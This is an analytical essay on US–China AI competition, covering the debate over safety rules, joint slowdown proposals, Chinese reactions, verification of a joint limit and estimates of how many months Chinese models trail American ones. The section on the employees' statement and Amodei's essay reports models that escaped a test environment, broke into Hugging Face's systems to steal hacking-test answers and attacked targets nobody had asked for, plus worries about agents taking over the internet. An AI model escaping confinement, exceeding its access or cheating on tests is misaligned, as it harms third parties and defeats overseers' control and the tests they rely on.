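Another answer is that scarcity teaches Chinese engineers to do more with less. By that logic, Alexander says, America should welcome safety rules a hundred times stricter, because they would make training more expensive and its own engineers more inventive, yet nobody who makes the argument accepts this conclusion. Some also say that a modest lead is safer than a large one, because a large one would frighten China into making chips its top priority. But anyone who wants a small lead can't object to safety rules on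 the grounds that they would shrink it.

Opposing safety rules while favouring chip sales is easier to defend if winning is defined differently. American Global Strategies' *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China* argues that the competition depends on who innovates and wins global adoption fastest, and that heavy-handed attempts to slow China are likely to backfire. It recommends low regulation and strong trade partnerships. On this view the two positions are consistent, since both spread American technology. Sacks has defined winning in much the same way, but in June he measured the lead in months and said every month counted. If he counts the months lost to a rule, he should also count those lost to chip sales.

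Krishnan accepts that there is "a lot of motivated reasoning" on this subject. That charge doesn't apply to him, because he thinks chip embargoes are probably good and remains wary of many safety rules. It also doesn't show that the rules are harmless, because a person with a bad argument for chip sales may still have a good one against regulation.

### Whether there is a race to lose

The sources discussed so far accept that being ahead matters, but Arbel and Tokson reject the idea of a race with a winner. They see no endpoint in AI like the Moon landing that ended the space race, only a continuing competition in which a lead brings small and temporary rewards. Graylin agrees, and in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he calls the belief that China would win if America slowed down "complete BS".

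Arbel and Tokson's main reason is that technical knowledge spreads to competitors. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released a rival four months later. Arbel and Tokson also doubt that the first company to reach a new level of capability can keep its customers, because users switch easily between models.

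They admit that some leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, where the advantage lies in factories and in skills that are hard to write down. AI developers train their models on chips, so by the same reasoning the American lead in compute could last even if rivals kept catching up in models.

The law professor Gilad Abiri argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that giving up safety rules for speed makes sense only if three things are true: the extra speed produces a lasting lead, the rules would have delayed development enough to matter, and being first adds more security than lightly governed AI takes away. He thinks all three are false. The first is the least settled, because even Sheehan, who stresses how far China has caught up, thinks American companies regained some of their advantage over the past year. Abiri is also arguing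 against removing safety oversight entirely, whereas Sacks accepts a 30-day review.

If there is no race, Congress can weigh AI rules by their costs and benefits, as it does rules for drugs or cars. *AI Regulation and the China Question* (Sunstein 2026) compares such rules to the Clean Air Act, which protects Americans from pollution at home whether or not China has a similar law. A rule that protects them from AI-driven fraud or hacking is worth having for the same reason, provided that it doesn't also hold back the AI they need for defence. A reader, Matt Reardon, objects that the rules in dispute instead target extreme risks, and that they restrict the same work that might let one country take everything once AI passes some threshold.

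Self-improvement is the threshold that most challenges the view that the AI race has no finish line. Arbel and Tokson responded to this challenge in May, before evidence of faster AI research appeared in the autumn. They think a lasting lead would require exponential growth, which they doubt will happen because returns usually diminish and hardware and electricity will eventually limit it. China would then catch up soon after its own systems began to improve themselves.

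But a temporary gap could be very large. If an American developer seven months ahead sped up tenfold, as in the earlier example, it would build a lead equal to three years of ordinary progress in little more than three months. Amodei compares a gap of that size to Marines against swordsmen. Diminishing returns might close the gap later, but they would prevent it only if they set in very quickly.

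Arbel and Tokson's better answer is that a country could make such a lead permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it into submission. They doubt that even very advanced AI could disarm China, because many of its nuclear systems are not on any network that an attacker could reach. China might also strike first if it saw the attempt coming. This answer holds however fast AI improves, as long as nuclear deterrence still works.

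Alexander would reject Arbel and Tokson's argument. He says people who take superintelligence seriously want to win because they fear dictators having it, and he defends safety rules because they cost little. Supporters of modest rules can therefore agree with him that the race is worth winning, but the case for the United States pausing alone depends on Arbel and Tokson being right.

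## The case for strict rules only if China adopts them too

Many people who want AI development to slow down still think the United States must stay ahead of China. They would let Congress adopt disclosure and testing rules at any time, because those rules impose little burden, but they would slow development itself only under an agreement that also binds Chinese developers.

Whether the United States could adopt a rule without China depends on how long the rule would delay American developers. One proposal would bar developers from using a new model in their own AI research for its first 60 to 90 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The United States could accept that delay without China doing the same if its lead is the six to nine months that Sacks claimed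 in June. But Lifland also thinks that making the risks of superintelligence very small would take many years of slowdown, and he says the American lead is nowhere near that long.

### Anthropic's conditions

In early June the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm, published a report on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Anthropic said slowing the technology down would probably be good if it could be done effectively. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic said this would require several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in several countries, to agree to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Developers would also need to know when a pause begins and ends and who checks compliance.

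According to EM360Tech, Anthropic reasoned that a slowdown could backfire if less cautious developers caught up while others paused. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai concludes that such a pause would be viable only if both the United States and China took part.

These conditions applied only to a slowdown. The testing and disclosure duties that Anthropic proposed in the same month need no Chinese agreement.

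American officials and technology executives gave the usual warning that a pause would hand China the lead, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*, even though Anthropic had made Chinese participation a condition of its proposal. A better objection is that this condition may be impossible to meet.

### The employees' statement

In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They were trying to steal the answers to the hacking test they were taking. Soon afterwards, on 28 July, employees of the main American developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 had signed by the next day (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and Willison gives a total of 1,324. The signatories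 included Amodei, OpenAI's Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

The signatories said the world lacks the technical and governance tools to control the pace of progress across the whole frontier, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that they wanted only the option of a pause, not a pause itself.

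Sam Altman said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow development with White House officials, and that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each developer might prefer that everyone slow down but loses ground if it slows down alone. A uniform American rule would solve this within the United States, but no government has authority over both American and Chinese developers.

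Signing required no sacrifice from the companies, so the statement is weak evidence that they would accept a binding limit. It is better evidence that senior people at the companies think they may soon need one.

### Amodei's September essay

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that developers must slow the improvement of their models' capabilities. He was convinced by AI's drastically faster progress since about the summer, which he attributed mostly to AI helping to build AI, and by the Hugging Face incident, in which a large group of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet.

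Pacing, as he uses the word, doesn't mean halting training. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety commitments, report incidents and assess how it trains models. Anthropic committed to this at once and called on governments to require it of the others.
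2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, while taking the difficulty of verifying compliance seriously.

*China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (The News International, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling the prospect of China moving ahead a "grave danger" to America and everyone else. He also said that the American lead limits how far the United States can slow down, so he wants to protect the lead while using some of it. According to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026), he repeated his call for tight controls on chips and chip-making equipment and asked Washington to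 crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. He also wanted a crackdown on Chinese distillation of American models.

Amodei wants Beijing to agree to a "speed limit" for AI development. At a minimum, he says, neither the United States nor China should use AI to develop biological weapons (Forlini 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). On 23 September he asked the UN Security Council to back a ban on such weapons (Stanciuc 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*). Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, had already called proposals for this kind of international agreement "disconnected from reality".

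Amodei's position is looser than the one Anthropic took in June. He says the steps need not happen in strict order, so American companies could slow down somewhat before China agrees to anything. He believes an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, but the American lead may be too short to provide that time. If the lead is six to nine months and Chinese developers keep a steady pace, a one-year American delay would put the Chinese developers at that level three to six months before the Americans. To prevent this, export controls would have to lengthen the lead considerably, or a deal with China would have to provide the rest of the time.

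Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Altman asked the US government to help arrange a coordinated slowdown, and told Fortune that Trump and Xi Jinping could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public. Trump rejected the idea, telling a crowd by telephone that "Whatever Dario said this weekend won't stop our progress".

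Amodei's follow-up of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), focuses mainly on domestic law. It proposes the 60-to-90-day waiting period that Lifland modelled, mandatory testing and outside evaluators. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also wants Washington to talk to China about safety while "holding the line on export controls". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China.

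### How China reacted

China's foreign ministry responded to the first essay within two days, dismissing the American discussion as "fear-mongering" that would hamper global governance of AI. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War script". *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, a Carnegie Endowment article by Zhuang and Sheehan (2026), describes editorials in the Global Times and China Daily, another state outlet. The two outlets accused Amodei of planning to hold Chinese companies back with export controls and then use the resulting lead to build a global safety regime without China. They also accused American companies of smearing China to justify heavy spending and regulation that keeps out rivals.

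A later Global Times article by Qi quotes Chinese experts who see no real difference between Americans who want to slow down and those who oppose any moratorium, because they think both want to contain China. They are partly right, since Amodei wants the United States to stay ahead and asked for a slowdown and tighter chip controls in the same essay. But Johnson wants to preserve the American lead, while Amodei is willing to give up some of it for safety, which would help Chinese developers if the controls failed.

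Some people outside the state media share the suspicion. Boris Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, told Forlini that the essay was an attempt to hang on to "a vanishing market lead".

Zhuang and Sheehan think that Chinese opinion is more open than the official statements suggest. They found much of the technology and policy community sceptical, partly about Amodei's motives and partly about whether a slowdown is feasible. But in conversations, a few influential people in Chinese AI policy expressed growing concern about frontier risks and an interest in pacing. The June and July proposals got some coverage in the Chinese press but drew no official attack. Zhuang and Sheehan argue that when a policy proposal comes with criticism of the Communist Party, the party will respond to the criticism. The comparison is imperfect, since a chief executive's essay published days before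 a summit would attract more attention anyway.

Since then officials have shown more concern about the risk but no more interest in slowing down. In mid-November *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The *Qiushi* article did not call for a slowdown, however, and the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". On 2 December Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "Development is paramount". He wanted rules to make AI systems trustworthy without holding back the technology, according to *China's AI Experts Reject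 US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026).

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, less than two weeks after Amodei's essay. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Xi said that the technology must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), which described the summit as short on breakthroughs.

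In his account of 10 November, Bessent also mentioned an expected exchange of best practices for testing models before release. Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day Trump said the two had agreed to "some joint guardrails", and Bessent said they had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. jacquesthibs notes that the Chinese government's account is brief and adds little.

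None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI. An incident channel could still help if a model escapes, because either government could quickly tell the other that the escape was not a deliberate attack. Beijing also discussed AI risk with Washington despite its anger at Amodei.

### What a joint limit would require

The two countries would first have to define what they were limiting. A cap on compute for AI research, which Lifland prefers, requires counting chips and checking how they are used. A waiting period requires knowing when a company starts using a model internally. Blocking dangerous models requires shared tests, and Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA told Forlini that the two countries had not even agreed on which models to test or how.

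They would also have to decide what happens to the gap between them. If both stopped where they are, China would be accepting a permanent American lead, whereas stopping at the same level of capability would let Chinese developers catch up first. Washington would presumably want the first arrangement and Beijing the second, and Anthropic's phrase "the same conditions" could mean either.

Verification is hard because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, as Anthropic conceded in June, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) separates methods that one country can use alone from those that need both. A government can watch construction sites by satellite, but it needs the other side's consent to put inspectors inside a data centre. Amodei's evaluators, whom he compares to the supervisors that regulators sometimes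 place in banks, could work inside a company and check that it was observing a waiting period. They would settle a dispute between governments only if China trusted the evaluators at Anthropic and the United States trusted those at Zhipu.

Verification would not need to be perfect. Suppose American developers are seven months ahead, both countries agree to work at half speed, and a Chinese developer secretly continues at full speed. It gains half a month on the Americans every month, so it would need 14 months to catch up. If inspectors discover this after four months, the Americans still have a five-month lead and can speed up again. But if the Chinese developer had automated its research and was working ten times as fast as usual, it would catch up in about three weeks. A limit is therefore much easier to enforce before AI research is automated, which leaves little time if Lifland and his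 colleagues are right about 2027.

China would face a different problem, because American cheating would widen the lead the United States already has. Either side could respond to cheating by resuming full-speed work, but that threat is credible only if the side making it has kept its staff and data centres ready. The United States could also tighten its chip controls or offer to relax them.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that Washington use the dialogue to draft joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* makes the same recommendations and adds that a longer American lead would provide time and leverage. This work is worth doing even if no deal is close, because governments can't negotiate seriously over a limit they can't check.

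### Whether the condition becomes an excuse

In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) reports often hearing that America must slow down but can't unless China does, and that China won't. Both claims about China need evidence, and many of the people who made this argument to Thompson admitted that they were not experts on the country.

The claim that America can't slow down alone holds only if the slowdown would last longer than America's lead. The claim also assumes that China could overtake, which *America First* questions because it says only one country can now produce a frontier model. The claim that China won't slow down is largely untested. Gao's remarks support it, but Trump has also rejected a slowdown, so Beijing has never had to answer an American offer. If each government waits for the other, both can keep going while saying they would prefer to stop.

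In a blog post, AI Impacts asks why the heads of the leading companies, who say the danger is enormous, can't simply agree to pause together. It names Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei. Three of the four have now spoken in favour of slowing down, but no joint slowdown has followed. That suggests the main obstacles are competition, the law and the US and Chinese governments, and that private agreement among executives isn't enough.

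The condition is an excuse when its supporters use it to oppose rules that don't need China's participation. Amodei doesn't do this, since he wants Congress to pass testing requirements and a waiting period now. Supporters could say what Chinese commitment would satisfy them and set a date for reviewing the talks. Without those details, anyone can endorse a joint slowdown without risking one. American voters may not wait for China. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, cited by josefely, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

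### Whether American restraint would change China's choice

Lifland instead wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and Beijing seemed determined to race, American developers would resume, as slowly as they could without losing.

An American pause would address the Chinese suspicion that talk of danger is a trick to keep Chinese companies behind, because American companies would be giving up part of their own lead. But they would have to give up enough of it to be convincing. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland's model suggests that this puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days,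 because the company's other research continues, so the delay gives Beijing little reason to be convinced.

A pause that cut further into the American lead would give Beijing a reason to stall. Every month of talks would shorten that lead by up to a month while Chinese developers kept working. A three-month pause could cut a seven-month lead to as little as four, and an open-ended one would let China decide how much of the lead to erase by prolonging the talks. A fixed end date would limit the loss, as would asking for a visible Chinese step before each extension. China would also gain less from stalling because its developers rely on distilling American models.

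American sincerity would not persuade everyone in China, however. Gao objects to restrictions that hinder development, whoever proposes them, and George Chen of The Asia Group told Forlini that Xi "will pursue his own agenda". Xi could still decide to slow down if the loss of control that *Qiushi* describes began to look like a threat to the party. American restraint alone seems unlikely to lead him to that decision, but evidence from American laboratories that the danger is real might help, particularly if the two governments share it through the new dialogue.

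## How far behind Chinese developers are

Published estimates put the best Chinese models two to ten months behind the best American ones in 2026. The most plausible range for models on sale in the second half of the year is four to seven months. Most of the shorter estimates come from public tests, on which Chinese models tend to do better than on secret ones.

The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. On 1 May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI 2026), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. In October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight model, China's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind closed models at hacking. The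 shortest and most recent of the main estimates comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026), which on 3 December put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, 93 days behind the best closed models on sale.

### From test scores to months

Epoch combines many tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. To measure the lag on a given day, it takes the highest-scoring Chinese model available and counts the time since the best American model last scored no higher. Epoch treats scores within one point of each other as equal. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese model passed it until May 2024, so the lag reached 14 months. No Chinese model in the data has passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, so by December 2025 the lag was about eight months.

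With this method, the lag grows by a day every day that no better Chinese model appears, then drops when one does. In Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on an index, a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published the Kimi weights on 4 November. By 3 December, the lag between the two models had grown to 93 days. A lag measured on the day of release is therefore shorter than an average over time, so people who cite these different measures often don't disagree.

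A single release can also change the estimated gap substantially. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, put DeepSeek V3 9.8 months behind in December 2024. Raschka puts DeepSeek-R1, released a month later, 130 days (about 4.3 months) behind. The two estimates use different indexes, but that probably doesn't explain such a large drop.

CAISI scores models with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. On CAISI's scale, a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

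p = 1 / (1 + 10^((δ − θ)/400)).

On CAISI's scale, a model 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260, so if DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time. The American model closest to DeepSeek V4 Pro in ability was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, so the lag by this measure is about eight months. Raschka's index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, uses similar methods.

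### Why percentages mislead

Some widely quoted figures express the gap as a percentage, which makes it look tiny. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, put it at 2.7 percent. The figure comes from a chess-style rating, in which people compare two models' answers to the same question and pick the better one. The leading models score about 1,450, so 2.7 percent is about 39 points. With a 39-point advantage, the stronger model wins 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)), or about 56 percent, of its comparisons with the weaker one.

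Only the 56 percent is meaningful, because the rating scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would leave every predicted vote unchanged but shrink the 2.7 percent gap to 1.6 percent. Subtracting 1,000 would raise it to nearly 9 percent. GPT-5.5 scores 57 percent higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro on CAISI's scale, but that scale has no natural zero either, so this doesn't mean CAISI found a gap twenty times as large as Stanford's.

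A 56 percent win rate also doesn't show how many months behind the weaker model is, because that depends on how fast the leader's rating has been rising. A 39-point gap is about four months if the leader's rating rises by ten points a month, and about eight if it rises by five. Voters may also see little difference between two models on everyday questions even when one is much better at long programming tasks.

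Bloomberg Intelligence reported a gap of 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). If these figures come from shares of questions answered correctly, the scale has a true zero and percentage gaps are meaningful, but their size still depends on how hard the questions are. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 3 percent below GPT-5.5 on one set of school competition mathematics (96 against 99) and 44 percent below it on a hard programming test (44 against 78). Adding easier questions would shrink the average gap without any change in the models.

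### Why the same model gets different lags

Evaluators have put DeepSeek V4 Pro two, five and eight months behind. The two-month figure comes from the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, on which V4 Pro roughly matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. yaroslavvb, using an Artificial Analysis index, got 2.2 months. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) matched it on short hacking tasks with a model five months older, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

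Most of the difference between the two-month and eight-month estimates comes from which tests the evaluator used and whether developers could see the questions beforehand. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, and some of them are secret. On three public sets of math problems, DeepSeek's model came within three points of GPT-5.5. It fell far behind on PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, and on a set of abstract puzzles that only a few outsiders may have seen, where it scored 46 percent to GPT-5.5's 79.

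Public test questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers can train models on similar ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis, found that open-weight models were eight to ten months behind on eight private tests but only four to six months behind on nine public ones.

The 17-test analysis doesn't come from a government, and it found an even longer lag on private tests. That weakens the objections that nobody outside CAISI can check its secret tests and that an American agency might like to find American models ahead. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* makes a similar objection, suggesting that CAISI probably has a political agenda. The evaluators' setup is a better reason for caution. AISI says its own testing probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it did not try to get the best performance from each one.

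Estimates of the gap can differ widely, as they do for Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that on 35 tests Moonshot published, K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after the release, found a larger gap. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In 41 attempts at exploiting flaws in a browser component, K3 never gained full control of a target, while the strongest models did so in about 20. The assessment covered only hacking, so it doesn't measure K3's other abilities. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, judged K3 at least four months behind overall, with a median guess of six. Raschka's index gives a gap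 of 95 days.

A test also can't separate good models once they all score above 95 percent, so a lag measured with it will look short. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, divides the history of open models into eras and compares the models of each era on the tests that mattered then. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, argues that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up". A fixed set of old tests would not measure performance on those new tasks.

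A single test score can imply two different lags. In the comments under the 17-test analysis, the author accepts that one DeepSeek V4 Pro score could put the model five months behind a group of models from November 2025, or eight to nine months behind Grok 4 and GPT-5 Pro. This is because the analysis matches models by the score thresholds they cross, and the author concedes that some of these thresholds may be judgement calls.

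#### Models that nobody outside can test

All these estimates compare models that evaluators can access. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. For example, OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but released the version in Epoch's data only on 16 April 2025. Counting from the announcement would have made the Chinese lag in December 2025 nearly 12 months instead of eight. This is a rough upper figure, because the announced version may have differed from the released one.

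Chinese developers hold models back too. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights up to 11 days after launching the model, and estimates of the lag that date the model from the publication of its weights don't count that delay. Chinese developers could also have unreleased models that are more capable than their released ones, and outsiders know no more about these than about unreleased American models.

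#### Open-weight and Chinese are not the same thing

Several of the estimates measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones, not how far China trails the United States. Epoch says the two gaps are similar because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the leading American models are closed. The best closed Chinese model in Epoch's 2025 data, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, scored 145.28, compared with 145.26 for Alibaba's best open model.

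The distinction between open-weight and Chinese models mattered more in 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1, an American open-weight model, was only 71 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's count. That may be why Epoch's average lag is three or four months for open-weight models but seven for Chinese ones. The best open-weight model is now the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months ahead of Amazon's Ergo, the best American one. The Chinese lag is therefore at most the open-weight lag on the same tests, since the best Chinese model of any kind is at least as good as the best Chinese open-weight model.

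### Whether the gap is closing

| Measure | Earlier lag | Latest lag | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, China against US, general ability | 4 months at its smallest | About 8 months (December 2025) | Wider than its minimum |
| Epoch AI, open against closed, general ability | 3 months (October 2025) | 4 months (May 2026) | Slightly wider |
| CAISI, general ability | 8 months (DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026) | 6 months (GLM-5.2, June 2026) | Narrower |
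| AISI, hacking | 6–10 months (most of 2025) | 4–7 months (mid-2026) | Narrower |
| Epoch AI, hacking | No earlier figure | 6–7 months (October 2026) | Unknown |
| Raschka, general ability, Chinese models at release | 130 days (DeepSeek-R1, January 2025) | 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026) | Narrower |
| *How far behind are open models?*, all tests | Smallest around January 2025 | 8–10 months on private tests, 4–6 on public ones | Wider |

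The measures that narrowed mostly use data from the middle of 2026 or later, so the lag probably shrank this year. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the newer Chinese model, from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), matched GPT-5.2, which was six months older. But CAISI's evidence for the narrowing has weaknesses. The GLM-5.2 assessment left out abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek V4 Pro had trailed badly, so the lags measured for the two models don't cover quite the same abilities. GLM-5.2 also did no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro on the secret PortBench test, scoring about 42 percent against 44, well within the margin of error. Z.ai had described its model as roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but on that test it was significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

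It is unclear whether the gap in hacking ability has widened or narrowed since the summer. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a model four months older on short tasks and one nearly seven months older on long simulated attacks. It warned that this did not predict whether open-weight models would match the much larger jumps it saw in April from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch later put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, but this doesn't show whether it has matched those jumps, because they happened roughly six to seven months before October. Epoch and AISI also use different tests, so their results can't be combined to show a trend.

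The Decoder interpreted a chart that CAISI published in May as showing a widening gap, and contrasted it with an Artificial Analysis chart on which the gap stayed about constant. CAISI itself wrote only that the American frontier tends to lead by roughly eight months. Both readings could be right, because the lag in months can hold steady while the difference in ability grows. Mowshowitz makes this point about Kimi K3, writing that it is fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models but that "the months are denser now". On Raschka's index, the best public score first passed 323 in early June and 337 at the start of September, and it stood at 368 in early December. Scores jump with each release, so these dates are only a rough guide to speed, but they are consistent with faster progress at the frontier. If progress is faster, a three-month lag today may mean a bigger difference in ability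 than it did a year ago.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) has the most optimistic trend for open models. It uses METR's data on the length of tasks, measured by how long they take people, that a model completes half the time. Mozilla found that open models lag by about 4.4 months. The length of task that models can manage doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. At the closed models' rate, a 4.4-month lead means they handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. If both trends continued from September 2026, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That schedule seems unlikely to hold, since followers can often speed up by copying the leader but lose that advantage once they draw level. Mozilla also favours open models, and it says that the gap resets with every release cycle.

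### Which estimate to set against a rule

A rule delays developers, so the delay should be compared with Chinese developers' lag in months, not as a percentage. The lag figure should also be recent, because Epoch's seven-month average includes the 14-month gap of 2024, which is weak evidence about 2027.

For a rule that only delays the release of finished models, the relevant gap is between the American and Chinese models on sale when a strong Chinese model arrives. If the 90-day review in the May draft of Trump's executive order had applied in full to every American model, Fable 5.1 would have come out on 30 November instead of 1 September, and Kimi K3.1 Pro would have led Raschka's index for 26 days. A 30-day review would have left the Americans 34 days ahead. GLM-5.2 was six months behind on CAISI's tests at its release, so by that measure a 90-day review would still have left the Americans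 about three months ahead. These estimates assume that Moonshot and Z.ai would have released their models on the same dates. The American companies would have had the better models in house throughout.

If rules slow development, the gap that matters is the one between developers' unreleased models. No public estimate covers these models, and the o3 example suggests that counting them could add months to the American lead. Only the developers could supply the figure, and American developers have a reason to be careful with it, because a long lead weakens the case against regulation and a short one worries investors.

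Four to seven months is the best working estimate of the lag for judging most proposals in Congress. It comes from AISI's and Epoch's tests of hacking, the ability that worries regulators most. CAISI's estimate of six months for general ability falls within that range, and the six to nine months that Sacks gave in June overlaps it. But these estimates don't cover Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had the shortest lag at release of any Chinese model in Raschka's comparison. Until CAISI or AISI publishes results for it, three months is a sensible lower bound, and a rule that delayed American models by that long could eliminate the lead in released models.

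## How much time rules cost the companies they bind

Testing and disclosure duties like those in the three state laws probably delay a developer's progress by a few days, or by a few weeks if their indirect effects are large. A review of finished models can delay each release by up to the length of the review, but it slows development much less. Chinese models trail by four to seven months, and only a rule that slows research itself could delay a developer that long.

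### From a bill to a number of days

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates that safety rules add 1 or 2 percent to training costs. He guesses that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, spend $5 million and $15 million a year, and he allows $25 million for a large company to do similar work itself. He expected GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would add at most a thousandth to that cost. People at AI companies told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a total ten times higher, or 1 percent. He adds perhaps another 1 percent for rules that safety advocates may seek next, such as outside audits.

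Against this he sets a tenfold American advantage in compute, which he thinks is worth one to two years. Adding 2 percent to the cost of training would cut that advantage to about 9.8-fold. To convert the loss into time, suppose that developers need T months to increase their training compute tenfold, growing at a steady rate. A rule that raises the cost of training by a share c then delays them by

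T × log10(1 + c) months.

| Added cost | Delay if T is 12 months | Delay if T is 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (testing alone) | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| 1% | 1.6 days | 3.2 days |
| 2% | 3 days | 6 days |
| 10% | 15 days | 30 days |
| Ten rules that each add 10% | 5 months | 10 months |

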